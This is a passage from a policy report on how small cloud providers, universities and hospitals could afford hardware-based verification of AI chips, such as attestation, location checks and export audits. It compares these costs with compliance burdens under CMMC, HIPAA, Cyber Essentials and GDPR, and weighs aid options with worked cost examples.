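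The best evidence would have come after November 2026, when the outside assessments were due to become widespread, but because of the suspension, nobody can now observe their effect. Some firms may have left defence work earlier in anticipation, but small firms also leave because they lose a contract, find better customers or close. To isolate the effect of CMMC, researchers would need to compare small contractors that handle sensitive information with similar ones that don't, before and after the rule.

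The Pentagon has since asked contractors for their views. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the Pentagon received over 1,100 responses, that more than half supported the suspension, and that the negative comments stressed the disproportionate effect on smaller businesses. Firms with complaints were probably the most likely to respond, so the responses are good evidence of which problems firms have but not of how common those problems are.

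EDUCAUSE, an association for IT in higher education, also responded to the CMMC program review, asking for more flexible requirements and better access to the Pentagon's compliance experts (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*). These requests are consistent with RAND's account that flexible rules are easier to fit to a campus but take more expertise to apply.

Some small firms faced Level 2 requirements although the Pentagon had intended them to need only Level 1. CSIS reports that large contractors increasingly imposed Level 2 on their subcontractors, including some whose work didn't require access to sensitive information. The contractors weren't sure whether they might need to share such information later, so they asked everyone for the higher level. AI developers could easily do the same. A developer that needs attested servers for one secret model may find it simpler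 to require them from every cloud provider it uses, even for work on public data.

The future of CMMC is undecided. For now, the Pentagon relies on self-assessments and some checks by government staff. In October, its task force outlined short- and medium-term steps to deal with the programme's long-standing problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

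### What audits found at health providers

Many organisations under US health-data rules are even less likely than defence contractors to have security staff. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers more than a million providers, insurers and related organisations, from hospital chains to small practices. Its security rules are partly flexible, in that an organisation must assess the risks to its patients' data and then choose suitable protections.

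Smaller providers had difficulty with the first step, the risk assessment. In a 2016 GAO report cited by Mitch and colleagues, these providers blamed their limited in-house expertise and the complexity of what regulators expected. A risk assessment has no standard answers, so a dentist with one receptionist and an outside IT contractor has to judge how likely a stolen laptop or a hacked email account is, and whether the office's precautions are good enough. The government offers templates and interactive tools for this, and it offers defence contractors help in other forms.

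In the early years, the US health department relied mainly on organisations' self-assessments. It rarely carried out formal audits, and usually only after a complaint or a data breach. When it began auditing a sample of organisations proactively, it found widespread violations, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards for electronic health records.

RAND doesn't break these results down by size, so we can't tell from them whether small providers did worse than large ones. But the results show that self-assessment can hide poor security for years, even when organisations report honestly, because somebody who misunderstands a requirement may believe they have met it. Defence contractors may have a similar problem. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two surveys, both by companies that sell compliance services, which found that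 contractors had become more confident about their security but less able to prove it.

The Cyber AB, which accredits CMMC's assessors, argues that there is no substitute for outside verification and that self-assessment has already failed. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the audits of defence contractors and health providers support the claim that self-assessment has failed. They also suggest that the Chip Security Act's option of a company statement is weak, at least where nobody checks the statement.

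There were also too few HIPAA investigators to audit every organisation. Their number fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, even though complaints and breaches rose sharply. At one point there were only 60, or about one for every 17,000 organisations. In 2024, the health department's inspector general found that the audits were also too narrow to assess properly how well organisations protected electronic records. A small provider was therefore unlikely to be audited and had little reason to spend scarce money preparing for it.

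### How far the comparison holds for AI chips

Small organisations would have much the same staffing problem with confidential computing. A hospital deciding which attestation results to accept needs similar judgement to a small practice doing a risk assessment, plus knowledge of firmware and certificates that few IT contractors have. The problem is smaller for location checks because NVIDIA's software collects and checks the evidence, so the Malaysian company mainly needs someone who can investigate a failed check. No supplier could collect and check all the evidence for CMMC, because CMMC assessors interview employees and read company policies as well as testing computers.

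CMMC's costs are therefore a poor guide to the cost of running Fleet Intelligence. They are more relevant to a company that wants to offer confidential computing to demanding customers, because it would have to document its procedures and keep them up to date. Even in that case, a server can produce in seconds some of the evidence that a CMMC assessor has to gather by hand.

Automated checks can be unreliable. In the payment card industry, many merchants have to pass automated scans of their networks. Mitch and colleagues cite independent tests in which some scanning tools didn't consistently detect known weaknesses, so businesses with serious problems sometimes received certificates. Cheap automated checks greatly help small owners, but only as long as governments and customers trust them. If smugglers learned to fool NVIDIA's tool, BIS would probably go back to inspections, which cost small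 owners far more per chip.

Inspections could create a queue like CMMC's, but routine attestation shouldn't, because a verifier can check thousands of chips without a human assessor. CMMC took more than five years from its start to reach 92 assessment organisations, while the Chip Security Act would give Commerce one year to issue its final rule. Inspectors who count chips and test a sample need less training than CMMC assessors, so the delay would probably be shorter. But if inspectors were scarce, small owners abroad could wait longest, since a trip to a site with 16 chips is hard to justify. Federal agencies facing a similar backlog for approved cloud services sometimes used unapproved ones, and customers who can't find a verified provider may likewise use an unverified one.

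Upkeep could be harder with attestation than under CMMC. A contractor's CMMC certificate generally lasts three years, and the company confirms once a year that it still complies. If it falls behind on updates between confirmations, it might not lose any business. With attestation, a single badly timed firmware update can lock the hospital's keys. Ongoing checks are better for security, and SC Media reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also wants CMMC to focus less on single points in time. But two administrators with other jobs can plan for a deadline every three years much more easily than for a check that can fail on any working day.

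Hardware-based verification depends on particular chips, and nothing in CMMC or HIPAA is quite like that. A defence contractor with a weak network can usually choose among several products or move its sensitive files to a separate system. If the processors in the Malaysian company's servers don't support confidential computing, training, advice and staff time won't change that. The company's costs might be close to zero with the right servers and very high with the wrong ones, so an average from defence contractors would be misleading either way.

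Leaving the market is also harder for a small cloud provider than for a small defence contractor. A machine shop that gives up defence work can go on making parts for tractors, but a company that rents out NVIDIA GPUs depends on NVIDIA for new chips and software, so it can't refuse NVIDIA's conditions and carry on as before. Small cloud providers might therefore put up with a heavier burden before they left, and a low number of departures wouldn't prove that the burden was light.

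Small American firms also had help from SBA, which spent months passing their complaints to the Pentagon before the suspension. Most of the companies that would have to verify exported chips are outside the US, so SBA doesn't represent them. They can comment on BIS's November rule, but NVIDIA doesn't have to seek comments on its own requirement.

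## Support measures and what is known of their results

Governments already help small firms with cybersecurity through measures such as free advice and grants, and similar help could make hardware-based verification easier for them to adopt. Most published results are counts of the firms that took part. A high count suggests that firms wanted the help, but not that it made them more secure.

| Measure | Main obstacle it addresses | Designed for AI compute? |
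|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | Too few skilled staff | Mostly not; one proposal covers frontier AI developers |
| Reference designs | Working out what to build | Mostly not; one proposal covers AI chips |
| Shared verifiers | Checking evidence and keeping reference values current | Yes |
| Accredited private auditors | Too few government inspectors, slow licences | Yes |
| Grants and tax relief | One-off costs | No |
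| Lighter duties | Fixed compliance costs | Yes, in export rules |
| Renting verified capacity | Unsuitable hardware, too few staff | Partly; the US military has a similar scheme for ordinary computing |

### Technical assistance

An adviser can explain a requirement to a small organisation, find the gaps in its systems and help it write the documents an assessor will ask for. Governments also offer training, templates and security testing. These measures address the lack of skilled staff, which was among the most common obstacles in IDC's survey of confidential computing.

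The US Defense Department's largest programme of this kind is Project Spectrum, which gives small and medium-sized contractors free tools, training and advisers. It had 21,535 participants in July 2025, according to GAO. If each was a separate company, the programme reached about 11% of the department's 200,000 suppliers. But GAO calls them "participating companies" in one place and "registered users" in another, so some may have done little more than open an account.

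More intensive help reached far fewer firms. About 1,600 contractors, under 1% of suppliers, used free services from the National Security Agency, such as scans of their internet-facing systems and simulated attacks on their internal networks. A mentoring programme had only 65 pairs of firms.

Industry representatives told GAO that the department's resources were generally helpful, but this doesn't show that participants were more likely to meet the 110 security requirements than similar firms without help. The outside assessments that the Pentagon has suspended could have provided a good test. The Pentagon has kept self-assessments (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*), so researchers would have to rely mostly on firms' own opinions of their security.

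The UK has a larger record of certification through its Cyber Essentials scheme, which covers five basic areas of security. According to DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, the basic version is a self-assessment that someone else verifies, and Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing. The National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber Essentials brochure* reports 37,298 basic certificates and 11,950 Plus certificates in the year to March 2025. Certificates are better evidence than sign-ups because an organisation has to meet a standard to get one.

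In a ten-year review of the scheme, 85% of certified organisations reported a better understanding of cyber risks, according to the NCSC. The NCSC also treats differences between certified and uncertified organisations as evidence that the scheme works, but organisations that choose to get certified were probably more careful to begin with. In *Trickle-down cyber economics* (2024), Joseph Jarnecki of the defence think tank RUSI sees some promising results but says low take-up makes it hard to know whether the scheme is good value for money.

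The British government also funds practical help and free Cyber Essentials certification for charities, legal aid firms and other small organisations in high-risk sectors, according to Computer Weekly's *Vulnerable organisations to get free Cyber Essentials support*. This programme is the closest British parallel to helping a small cloud company with attestation, but it doesn't seem to have a published evaluation. DSIT's impact evaluation covers the whole scheme, including organisations that paid for their own certification, so it can't show what the free help achieved.

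A government that wanted to offer advice on attestation would first have to find advisers. The NCSC accredits consultants who help small organisations reach the Cyber Essentials standard, and Catherine H of the NCSC reports that the 100th consultant joined a little over a year after the scheme began. A similar scheme for verification would probably grow more slowly, because far fewer consultants know about GPU firmware than about basic security.

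Advice also can't make up for an unclear rule. SC Media reports complaints from defence contractors that the government marks sensitive information inconsistently. An adviser can't tell a firm exactly what to protect if the government doesn't know. Similarly, advisers on location checks would need BIS to decide how far a chip may appear to be from its registered site before the check fails.

### Government experts for AI developers

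In a RAND proposal specifically for AI companies, Mitch and colleagues suggest that US agencies could test the defences of frontier developers (those building the most advanced models), help vet their staff and share intelligence about attackers.

In a red-team exercise, government specialists imitate a foreign intelligence service and try to break in. Some of these teams can use classified information about real attackers, which private security firms usually can't. They also work longer. The US cybersecurity agency CISA spent eight months on one exercise, while Mitch and colleagues found that private firms typically take two to three months.

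Such exercises are unlikely to reach many small organisations. A team that spent eight months on every client could finish three exercises in two years. Government red teams already have too few staff to meet demand, and CISA's red team lost staff in early 2025. The proposal is also limited to US-based developers, so the Malaysian company wouldn't qualify. A small American developer might, but it would compete with much larger companies for the same few specialists.

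Staff vetting has similar limits. Only US citizens can get full security clearances, so requiring them would exclude many researchers at a typical university lab. Mitch and colleagues suggest a lighter background check that might cover foreigners, but the government would need new legal powers and procedures to carry it out.

Threat intelligence would be easier to extend to small firms because sending the same warning to more people costs little. But a team of two administrators can't read everything. Mitch and colleagues say that too much information can crowd out important warnings, and that industry made little use of several government information-sharing platforms. A short notice that a particular firmware version has a serious flaw would be much more useful to the Malaysian company than a weekly report on foreign hackers.

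Developers may not want government testers in their systems, because testing could expose trade secrets, break the developers' promises to protect customers' data or reveal weaknesses that lead to more regulation. Mitch and colleagues propose that the two sides agree in advance on what the testers may access and how they may share their findings. They could start with a "purple team" exercise, in which the company's own security staff watch the simulated attack and learn from it. That would suit a small team well, although the company would have to spare someone to watch. A small cloud company would probably also need its tenants' permission before letting testers near their work.

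### Published reference designs

A reference design is a working system that others can copy. The US standards institute NIST builds such systems with technology vendors and publishes instructions for reproducing them, which spares a small organisation much of the work of choosing components and getting them to work together.

NIST's *Hardware Security* lists several support measures relevant to verification. One, from 2015, was a prototype for determining where cloud computing takes place, described in enough detail for others to reproduce it. Another uses hardware roots of trust to show that cloud workloads run on trusted machines in a trusted place. A third lets buyers check that the parts inside a new computer are genuine, which could help a university that buys used servers from a reseller. NIST has also published a prototype that uses confidential computing to protect the keys that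 machines use to identify themselves.

NIST developed these designs for cloud data centres and ordinary computers, so a small GPU owner would have to adapt them. The NIST list describes what each design does but doesn't show that a team of two could build it. A useful evaluation would give the instructions to several small operators and record how many built a working system and how long it took.

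Reference designs also go out of date. NVIDIA's list of supported configurations has changed within months, so a guide to an eight-GPU server would need testing and revision several times a year. That maintenance may be more useful to a small organisation than the original guide.

Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures for protecting AI models with existing security standards and found that confidential computing was among those without a detailed standard. They recommend government support for testing it at large scale. A public standard would reach small organisations much better than red teams would, because anyone can use it. NIST can be slow to produce standards, though it has started a pilot project to publish early drafts faster. Mitch and colleagues warn that a hasty standard could lock in a method before anyone knows what works best.

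IFP proposes a public programme, costing about $30 million over three years, to develop an open design for a tamper-proof enclosure and a separate processor that checks claims about how an AI chip is used. The programme would aim to produce a prototype that chipmakers could turn into products. IFP argues that no company has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives to build this soon enough.

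Small owners wouldn't benefit from IFP's design until they bought new chips that included it. But an open design would let outside experts look for flaws, so a customer would no longer have to rely entirely on the chipmaker's word.

### Shared verifiers

A shared verifier checks attestations for many organisations, so they don't each need their own expert in certificates and reference values. NVIDIA and Intel already run such services. A group of universities or small cloud companies could also set one up, or a public agency could run one.

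Suppose 20 universities, each with 200 chips, shared one specialist at $240,000 a year, the amount CBO expects a BIS employee to cost. Each university would pay $12,000, or $60 per chip, compared with $1,200 per chip if it hired its own specialist. When one university ran into a problem with a new firmware version, the specialist could warn the others. The saving would be smaller if the universities owned different servers, because the specialist would have to keep reference values for every model.

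The main drawback is that everyone depends on the same service. If a verifier works 99.9% of the time, it's unavailable for about nine hours a year:

$$0.001 \times 8{,}760 \approx 8.8\ \text{hours}.$$

If a machine needs two verification services that are each down for about 8.8 hours a year, and they fail independently, it can't be verified for about 17.5 hours a year. If either service is enough, verification is unavailable for less than a minute a year. A small organisation therefore benefits from a second verifier only if it can replace the first. Intel's service usually can't replace NVIDIA's, because it relies on NVIDIA to check the GPUs.

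A consortium could reduce this risk by keeping its own copies of NVIDIA's reference values and certificate data, as NVIDIA's Trust Outpost product allows. During an outage, it could also accept a recent verification result for a few hours. But a machine compromised after that check would still count as safe during those hours, so a hospital might reasonably reject this option.

A second verifier also wouldn't help with a mistake in the reference values, since both verifiers would get them from NVIDIA. The consortium would have a better chance of getting such a mistake fixed, because its 20 universities would together have 4,000 chips and NVIDIA would probably respond to them faster than to one university with 200.

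A public verifier might be more independent of NVIDIA, but foreign customers may not want a government to know which machines they use. The verifier needs to see only the signed measurements, not patient records or model weights. The measurements still identify particular chips, so the verifier should delete them when it no longer needs them. Many customers would probably prefer a verifier in their own country.

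It would be useful to know how often honest owners fail a check and how many days they need to resolve a failure, because the number of GPUs connected to a verifier doesn't show how well it works for small organisations. Even a free service could be expensive for them if most failures at small sites took a week to resolve.

### Accredited private auditors

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants private firms to do export inspections that BIS doesn't have the staff for. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes that the importer hire a BIS-accredited auditor. The auditor would visit the data centre at random times, verify the number of servers and inspect a few closely. BIS would approve each auditor's plan and could penalise an auditor that didn't follow it. Accounting firms, inspection companies and chipmakers could all apply for accreditation.

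BIS needs help enforcing export controls. Grunewald says it has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and carries out about 1,500 checks a year across all controlled goods. Salehi (2026) reports in *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* that a Commerce Department audit found officials didn't always check the final location of controlled goods shipped to China. BIS reports a major increase in enforcement staff this year. The government has also requested $450 million for the agency in 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald don't think that would fully close the gap.

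Grunewald estimates that 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or $2.50 per chip and just under $3,000 per inspection.

The estimate assumes that auditors visit sites with more chips more often. If they visited strictly in proportion to the number of chips, a university with 200 would get

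$$840 \times \frac{200}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.17$$

visits a year, or one every six years. That would be a very light burden, at about $500 a year before the university's own staff time. But a smuggler posing as a small buyer could have the chips in China long before anyone visited. An auditor who came every six months to catch this would cost the university about $6,000 a year, or $30 per chip. Grunewald's claim that compliance costs would be negligible is therefore more convincing for large sites. Even $30 is only about 0.1% of the price of a chip, though.

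The proposal could help small buyers most by saving them time. BIS could create a licence exception for exports that an approved auditor monitors. For the Malaysian company, avoiding a three-month wait for its next 400 chips would be worth far more than any plausible audit fee. If BIS instead made audits a condition of the licence, the company would pay for the auditor and still have to wait.

Importers may look for auditors who are likely to find little. There is some evidence from the clothing industry that it matters who employs the auditor. In *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, Palmarozzo (2023) compared four ways in which a global clothing brand sourced auditors for its suppliers, and found that the brand's own auditors recorded more violations. The difference might be smaller for chip audits, because counting chips leaves less room for judgement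 than assessing working conditions. BIS could also choose the auditor itself and bill the importer.

Accreditation can also fail. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) examined how the Pentagon authorises private firms to assess its contractors, and found critical weaknesses, according to Shaw's *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks*. BIS would need to supervise the auditors as well as accredit them. Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that three employees could set up the programme in two to five months and 6 to 14 could run it.

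The detection rate and the costs are still predictions, which a trial in one country could test. BIS could include some small sites in the trial and have its own officers revisit a sample to see what the private auditors had missed.

### Grants and tax relief

A grant pays part of the cost of equipment or outside help. Under an Irish scheme, a small or medium-sized company could first have a security expert review its systems for €3,000, with the government paying 80%. It could then apply for a grant covering 80% of the cost of the recommended improvements, up to €60,000. *NCSC NCC-IE Cyber Security Improvement Grant* (2026), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, reports 116 applications and 50 awards over three rounds, worth €1.74 million in total.

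The average award was about €34,900, so a typical company would have paid roughly €8,700 itself. Only 2 of 23 applicants got a grant in the first round, compared with 31 of 52 in the next.

NCSC Ireland concludes that the grants improved the security of all 50 companies. That's plausible, since they spent the money on things like backups, staff training and network security. But the evaluation counts awards and doesn't report how secure the companies were before and after. A better test was possible, because every company had already had an expert review. The same experts could have returned a year later to see which problems remained, and compared the 50 companies with the unsuccessful applicants.

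The US has considered grants for defence contractors. Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II* describes a proposed $50 million programme to help small businesses and newcomers with certification costs. The Pentagon expected about 76,000 businesses to need an outside assessment, at a cost of at least $104,670 each. If the programme covered that whole amount, it could help

$$\frac{50{,}000{,}000}{104{,}670} \approx 478$$

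of them, or about 0.6%. Paying 80%, as in Ireland, would raise the number to only about 600. A government with a small budget would reach more organisations by paying for a shared service.

For AI compute, grants would work best for one-off expenses, such as replacing an unsupported processor or buying a test server. They would be less useful for the salary of someone who keeps reference values up to date, because that cost continues after the grant ends. A grant could also be wasted if a chipmaker dropped support for the new equipment a year or two later.

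Tax relief usually lets a company deduct some of its spending from its tax bill. Claiming it is simpler than applying for a grant, but the company has to pay first and may not benefit if it makes no profit. Universities and charities often pay little or no tax on their income, so tax relief would not help many of them.

### Lighter duties for small or low-risk holders

A government can also ask less of small organisations by exempting them, inspecting them less often or giving them more time to respond. Unlike a grant, this cuts the fixed compliance cost without spending public money.

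Smugglers may pose as small buyers to qualify for exemptions. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga criticises the AI Diffusion framework's exemption for orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year, arguing that anyone can set up a shell company online within days for a few thousand dollars and use it to buy $42.5 million worth of chips.

Burga proposed lowering the limit on purchases without a licence to 200 chips a year in countries with a higher risk of diversion, including Malaysia. The limit would stay at 1,700 for chips with approved security features. A Malaysian company that wanted 400 chips in a year could buy them all without a licence if they supported ping-based location checks, but only 200 if they didn't.

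This plan is attractive partly because the chipmaker would do the paperwork, applying once for each chip model. BIS would then treat all identical chips the same way. A small buyer wouldn't have to prove anything about its own security, but its chips would have to keep answering the location checks. If somebody took a chip offline to hide it, BIS would notice the missing replies.

The location checks are the stronger part of the proposal, because the lower limit on its own would barely raise a smuggler's costs. To get 3,400 chips, a smuggler would need 2 shell companies under a limit of 1,700 and 17 under a limit of 200. At $3,000 each, 17 companies would cost $51,000, compared with $85 million for the chips. But they would leave many more addresses, bank accounts and deliveries for investigators to notice.

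Exempting universities as a category would also be risky. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, lists university acquisitions among the ways restricted NVIDIA chips still reach China. An exemption should therefore depend on more than the buyer's name, though this is no reason to suspect an ordinary university.

BIS decided not to enforce the framework that Burga's plan was meant to amend, so the plan has no results to judge. As a precedent, Burga cites a 2016 rule that exempted data from some export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard. All the major US cloud providers now offer services that meet that standard, which shows that large companies will build a security feature to get easier treatment. It also suggests that small firms can benefit by renting the feature from them, but Burga doesn't give figures on how many did.

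The best compromise is probably to keep cheap, automatic checks for all owners and reduce the manual work for small ones. A small owner could answer the same pings as a hyperscaler but have a month to explain a failed check, and BIS could provide a standard form for the explanation. This would also give smugglers more time, so BIS would need to be able to shorten the deadline if it had other evidence against the owner.

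### Renting capacity that someone else has verified

A small organisation can avoid many of these problems by renting from a provider that already has suitable servers and staff. The provider handles the hardware, firmware and attestation. The tenant gets a result it can check, but still has to manage its own software and decide who gets the decryption keys.

The US military is trying something similar for ordinary computing. GAO describes Valion Cloud, a pilot that gives small contractors a secure cloud for handling sensitive information, so they don't have to bring all their own systems up to the same standard. It had 75 participants in July 2025. The Army is also planning a marketplace where small firms can choose between several providers of secure computing. So far, the figures cover only how many firms have joined, not how many later met the security requirements or what they paid compared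 with firms that upgraded their own systems.

Unlike advice or a shared verifier, renting compute for AI work removes the need to replace unsupported servers. It also makes the tenant dependent on the provider's prices and reliability. A tenant can reduce that risk by keeping its software able to run on more than one cloud. It would still need to approve each provider's reference values separately, which takes some work even if it never switches.

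Renting won't help organisations that earn their income from chips they own. The Malaysian company could rent verified servers from a hyperscaler and offer them to the hospital with local support, but it would be paying a competitor while its own 400 chips stood idle.

### How a university with 200 chips might choose

Suppose a university in Brazil owns 200 H100s in 25 servers. Two administrators manage them. A hospital will share patient records for a research project only if the university proves that the administrators can't read the records. The university also hopes to buy more chips next year, and its supplier may ask for evidence that its current chips are still on campus. The university can hire an adviser, join the shared verifier with 19 other universities or rent verified chips. The prices below are assumptions.

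| Option | Cost | What it would achieve | What it would leave undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser for 10 days | $15,000 | Find out which servers qualify; set up one of them; train the administrators | Checks after every later update; replacement of unsuitable servers |
| Shared verifier for a year | $12,000, plus $18,400 of staff time | Check evidence; keep NVIDIA's reference values current; explain failed checks | Setting up the servers; measuring the university's own software; replacement of unsuitable servers |
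| 16 rented chips for three months | About $70,000 | Provide suitable, isolated hardware straight away | Approving the university's own software; any proof about its own 200 chips |

The adviser would probably be most useful on the first day. If 10 of the 25 servers have processors that don't support confidential computing, the university can't use 80 of its chips for the hospital's project, and it should know that before it pays for anything else. But an adviser who leaves after 10 days can't help when a firmware update causes a failed check two months later.

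The shared verifier would make sense if the university often had projects like this. The $18,400 assumes that the administrators spend 160 hours a year on the servers at CBO's rate of about $115 an hour, which is high for Brazil. The total of $30,400 would pay for 16 rented chips for

$$\frac{30{,}400}{16 \times 2} = 950\ \text{hours},$$

or just under six weeks. If the university needs 16 verified chips for longer than that each year, using its own would be cheaper, provided that enough of its servers qualify and other researchers can spare them.

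For a single three-month project, the university might still prefer to rent. Renting would cost about $40,000 more than the shared verifier, but the university could start without rebuilding its servers or taking them away from other users. It shouldn't move all its work to rented chips, though, because renting 200 of them around the clock would cost about $3.5 million a year, and most of its research doesn't involve secrets.

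None of the three options fully meets the supplier's request. An adviser could help fix a slow network connection, and the consortium's specialist could investigate failed location checks. Someone would still have to run a landmark server close enough to the campus. If nobody did, the university might need an inspection, which would cost roughly $3,000 if Grunewald's estimate holds for a single site in Brazil.

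A sensible plan would be to hire the adviser for two days to test the servers, rent chips for the hospital's project, and join the consortium once a second project needs the same protection. Both administrators should learn from the start how to measure and approve the university's own software. If only one of them knows how to approve an update, that person's holiday could stop the hospital's project for two weeks.

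## Economic theory and studies of compliance costs in other markets

Simple arithmetic shows that grants, advisers and shared verifiers could keep many small operators in business and still leave almost all compute with the large ones. Economists have measured how firms of different sizes responded to privacy, financial and other rules, but never to hardware-based verification.

### The smallest operator that can afford verification

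Suppose an operator earns a margin $m$ per chip each year after paying for everything except verification, which has a fixed compliance cost $F$. To cover that cost, it needs at least

$$n_{\min} = \frac{F}{m}$$

chips. With the $250,000 assumed earlier for $F$ and a margin of $1,000, the minimum is 250 chips. The Malaysian company has 400, so it would keep $150,000 of its $400,000 margin. An operator with 16,384 chips would keep more than 98% of its margin.

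The minimum depends heavily on both numbers:

| Situation | Fixed cost | Margin per chip | Minimum size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | $250,000 | $1,000 | 250 chips |
| Aid lowers the fixed cost | $100,000 | $1,000 | 100 chips |
| Rental prices fall and halve the margin | $250,000 | $500 | 500 chips |
| The vendor automates the check | $9,200 | $1,000 | 10 chips |

If the margin halves, the Malaysian company is too small, even though the cost of verification hasn't changed. The fixed cost may also be higher for small firms than for large ones. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that large firms can hire compliance teams, while small ones have to pay consultants or build the skills from scratch.

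Now suppose 1,000 firms have 150 chips each, and none can afford verification at $250,000. If aid lowers the cost to $100,000, all of them can, and each keeps $50,000 a year. That's a big success if the aim is to save small firms. But together they own 150,000 chips, which is 1.5% of a market of 10 million. Without the aid, the firms would probably sell their chips, perhaps to other small operators, so the aid changes the market shares of small and large operators by at most 1.5 percentage points.

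How the aid lowers the cost also matters. A grant of $150,000 a year to each firm would cost $150 million and preserve $50 million of profit. A shared verifier that reduced the work would be much better value, because nobody would have to pay for the work it saved. A government might still choose grants if it wanted hospitals and universities to have a local provider, but the grants are unlikely to make compute much less concentrated.

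The formula works better for firms deciding whether to enter the market than for firms already in it. Suppose $7,000 of each chip's yearly cost is the purchase price spread over its life. An operator that has already paid for its chips and can't resell them would keep operating as long as it earned more than its running costs. Leaving out the purchase price, its margin is $8,000 per chip, so it needs only 32 chips to stay in business. A rule could therefore deter many newcomers before it drove out many existing firms.

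### How verification could help newcomers

The formula treats the margin as fixed, but verification might raise it. A hospital may refuse to use an unknown provider, and a supplier may hesitate to ship chips to one. Hyperscalers have this problem much less because customers already know them, so a newcomer could gain more from verification than a hyperscaler would.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that many buyers in countries where the US restricts chip sales would want to prove that they are meeting the conditions of their export licences, and that verification could help them do so.

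The Malaysian company wouldn't need many extra customers to recover its costs. At $2 per chip-hour, each additional percentage point of time that its 400 chips are rented out brings in about $70,000 a year. If verification raised the share of time rented from 70% to 73.6%, the extra revenue would cover the $250,000, ignoring the additional electricity. An operator with 16 chips would have to raise it from 70% to 159%, which is impossible. So the argument is plausible for small cloud companies but not for the very smallest owners, unless somebody else bears most of the fixed cost.

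Some evidence from US financial rules suggests that outside checks can earn trust. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires larger listed companies to pay an auditor to assess their internal financial controls, and later amendments exempt many smaller and newer ones. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) reviews studies of newer companies with lighter duties. These companies tended to sell their shares more cheaply when they first listed, and one study found wider gaps between the buying and selling prices of their shares. Both findings suggest that investors wanted compensation for knowing less.

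But these companies could also disclose less in other ways, so the missing audit may explain only part of the difference. Some exempt companies pay for the audit anyway, presumably because they expect to benefit. Credit-rating agencies gave GAO mixed views on whether a voluntary audit helps.

For AI compute, the trust argument holds only if customers now turn down small providers because they can't verify them, and would accept evidence from the hardware. ANSSI's advice to choose a provider that the customer already trusts would weaken the hardware's effect on that choice. For the argument to apply to export licences, BIS would have to give weight to the evidence, which it hasn't promised to do. If every provider has to be verified, verification also can't set a newcomer apart, although it could still help the newcomer catch up a little with the hyperscalers.

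Another way to help newcomers is for the chipmaker to pay for verification and recover the cost through its prices. Every owner then pays an amount $v$ per chip, and the minimum size becomes

$$n_{\min} = \frac{F}{m-v}.$$

If $v$ is $12.50 (the highest estimate for a landmark network serving a million chips) and $F$ is $9,200 (the staff time for an automated check), an operator still needs only 10 chips, so the disadvantage of being small almost disappears. This case is realistic for location checks but not for the hospital's isolated servers.

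Relying on one supplier could also reduce small clouds' profits. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models a company that provides an AI model and the firms that build products on it. In the model, policies that make those firms compete on quality tend to reduce their profits and increase the provider's. Small clouds might similarly compete on security while NVIDIA made most of the money, but only if NVIDIA earned more when clouds improved their security, for instance by selling them newer chips or paid licences. In the same model, compute subsidies benefit consumers when compute and data preparation are both cheap, so a subsidy that does little now could become more useful as compute costs fall.

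Renting verified chips lowers the cost of entry even further, because a start-up doesn't need any chips of its own, but it makes the start-up dependent on the provider. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) draws on older economic theory in which suppliers of products that are hard to switch away from first invest in winning customers and later "harvest" them through higher prices.

Suppose the hospital would have to spend $20,000 to move its software and approve another provider's reference values. Its 16 chips cost about $280,000 a year, so its current provider could charge about 7% more than a rival for a year before moving became worthwhile. If the hospital planned to rent the chips for two more years, the provider could charge only about 3.6% more. A common attestation format would reduce the cost of moving, and so the markup a provider could charge. A small tenant can still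 get compute if hyperscalers own most verified capacity, but its spending then adds to their market share.

### Concentration after the EU's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforceable from 25 May 2018, is a good test of whether customers switch to large suppliers when a rule makes them worry about compliance. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the outside vendors that websites use for advertising, hosting, visitor statistics and similar services. They scanned 27,303 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018 and recorded which vendors each site contacted when a user in France opened its homepage.

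A week after the deadline, the average site had cut its vendors by about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. To see whether large vendors gained, Johnson and colleagues used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all vendors' market shares in per cent:

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_j s_j^2.$$

The index is 10,000 if one vendor has the whole market and close to zero if there are many tiny ones. It rose by 17%, from 146 to 171, and by 25% in advertising. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one of them, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. The index fell slightly among vendors other than Google and Facebook.

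By the end of the year, both the number of vendors and the overall index were back to about their original levels, though advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated. Johnson and colleagues had only one scan from before the deadline, and they had no control group because websites outside the EU also have to follow the GDPR if they target EU users. The sudden drop is still convincing evidence of an effect, because about three-quarters of it happened within days of the deadline. The recovery is harder to interpret, because websites had already been adding vendors for years. Sites may also have realised that they could safely relax their compliance, since regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020.

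Customers of AI clouds would behave like these websites only if they could drop a small provider easily and thought a large one was less risky. A website with 14 vendors can remove one in an afternoon, but a hospital may have only one AI cloud, and moving its data and software is much more work. Scarce chips would also make customers less choosy. On the other hand, NVIDIA can withhold chips from companies that don't comply, so any shift towards large providers might last longer than it did under a weakly enforced law.

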